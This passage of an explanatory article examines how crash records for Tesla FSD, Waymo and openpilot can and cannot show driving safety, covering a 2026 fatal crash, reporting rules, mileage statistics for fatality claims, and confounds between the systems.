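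Saying that self-driving software was "engaged" during a crash can be misleading, because the driver may have overridden it. On 19 June 2026, in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and killed a woman in her home. The driver had told police that the car's self-driving software, FSD, was on, as Fortune (2026) reported. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed this, but data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The finding is preliminary, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

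Crash statistics can also miss crashes that the software helped cause. Tesla counts a crash against FSD in its safety statistics only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. If the software steers badly and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves the crash out, but it still falls within NHTSA's 30-second window.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so their record does not depend on how closely a person at the wheel was watching. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a system with several layers of protection around the learned driver.

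Waymo argues against a single network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how such a network reaches its decisions. A separate onboard system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path is unsafe. Waymo calls this layer independent, meaning that it is separate software, not an outside inspector. Geiger and Straehle's safety layer relies only on calculated worst cases, while Waymo's also relies partly on reinforcement learning (RL).

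Simulation plays a large role in both training and testing. Waymo considers replayed traffic insufficient, so it uses closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the simulated car. It says this also makes RL practical. Another AI system, the Critic, searches for undesirable behaviour in the millions of miles the cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

Waymo's research papers are more informative about imitation. BC-SAC combined cloning with a safety reward in 2022, but a paper from that year doesn't show what the cars run now. The evidence supports only that Waymo has studied imitation closely and that its current system also relies on much else.

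Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer where they operate. In a comparison published in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than their benchmark for human drivers. This is substantial evidence about the whole service, but it comes from the company itself, and crash counts omit other kinds of harm. For example, the senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency crews at a shooting.

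### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's distance is short for measuring them. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile and drives *M* miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rM*). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5% when *r* is the human rate:

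$$e^{-rM}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad M\ge\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

The fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is close to recent US rates. It needs 250 million if the benchmark is 1.20, NHTSA's estimate for 2024. Any death increases the number of miles needed.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.09 | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.20 |
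|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 395 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 525 million |

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. So even a record of no deaths over that distance could not settle whether a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. To have an 80% chance of showing an improvement, a fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have to drive far more, roughly 13 billion miles.

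These calculations also assume that the software stays the same. If a company split 200 million miles equally among five versions, each would have 40 million. With no deaths in that distance, the company could rule out only death rates above 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles of driving. Waymo's injury comparison can therefore be informative when a comparison of deaths is not. But a policy that avoids minor collisions may not avoid fatal ones to the same degree.

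### Why these records rarely isolate the training method

Even a perfect crash count would reflect the whole car, its surroundings and often its driver, and the three systems differ in almost everything that could affect that count.

| | openpilot (2025 study) | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, with radar for speed control | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
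| Person at the wheel | Required | Required | None |
| Roads | Wherever users switch it on | Wherever users switch it on | Areas with detailed maps |
| Other protection | Conventional cruise control | System to detect poor visibility | Separate check of every planned path |
| Main public evidence | Share of driving with the system on | Crash reports, mostly redacted | The company's crash comparisons |

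If Waymo has fewer crashes per mile than Tesla, the reason could be lidar, maps, easier roads or the onboard check rather than the training method. So a poor record for FSD would not show that BC had failed.

Human supervision hides a policy's own error rate. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99 out of 100, so it crashes once every million miles. A second policy makes half as many mistakes, but its drivers trust it more and catch only 98 out of 100, so it crashes just as often. The crash rates don't show that the second policy is better. They are also a poor guide to how safe either policy would be without a driver, because they mostly reflect how well the drivers catch mistakes.

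Comparisons with ordinary drivers are also difficult because NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody outside the companies can turn the crash reports into rates. Electrek finds that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, but acknowledges that Tesla's cars probably also drive the most miles with such systems on.

Tesla publishes its own crash rates, but Senator Markey's office lists several faults in them. Tesla compared crashes in which its airbags deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and lacks many modern safety features. Its automatic reporting can miss crashes that destroy the car's communication system, so the worst crashes are among the most likely to be missed. The senators are pressing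 for stricter rules and rely largely on a Reuters investigation, but the first two objections are about the choice of comparison and are valid whatever one thinks of Tesla.

Tesla's newest service will remove one of these obstacles. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. The fleet has an estimated 1,000 vehicles, so it will need a long time to build up a useful record.

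To measure the effect of training on the road, a company would have to randomly assign cars two versions that differ only in how they learned, then count crashes. comma.ai's trial had some of these features, but it compared two forms of practice and measured use rather than crashes. At one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, each group of cars would have to drive about 280 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth difference in crash rate. A small developer's cars could not cover that distance. By Tesla's own figure, its whole fleet drives further than that in a day, though FSD is on for only part of the distance.
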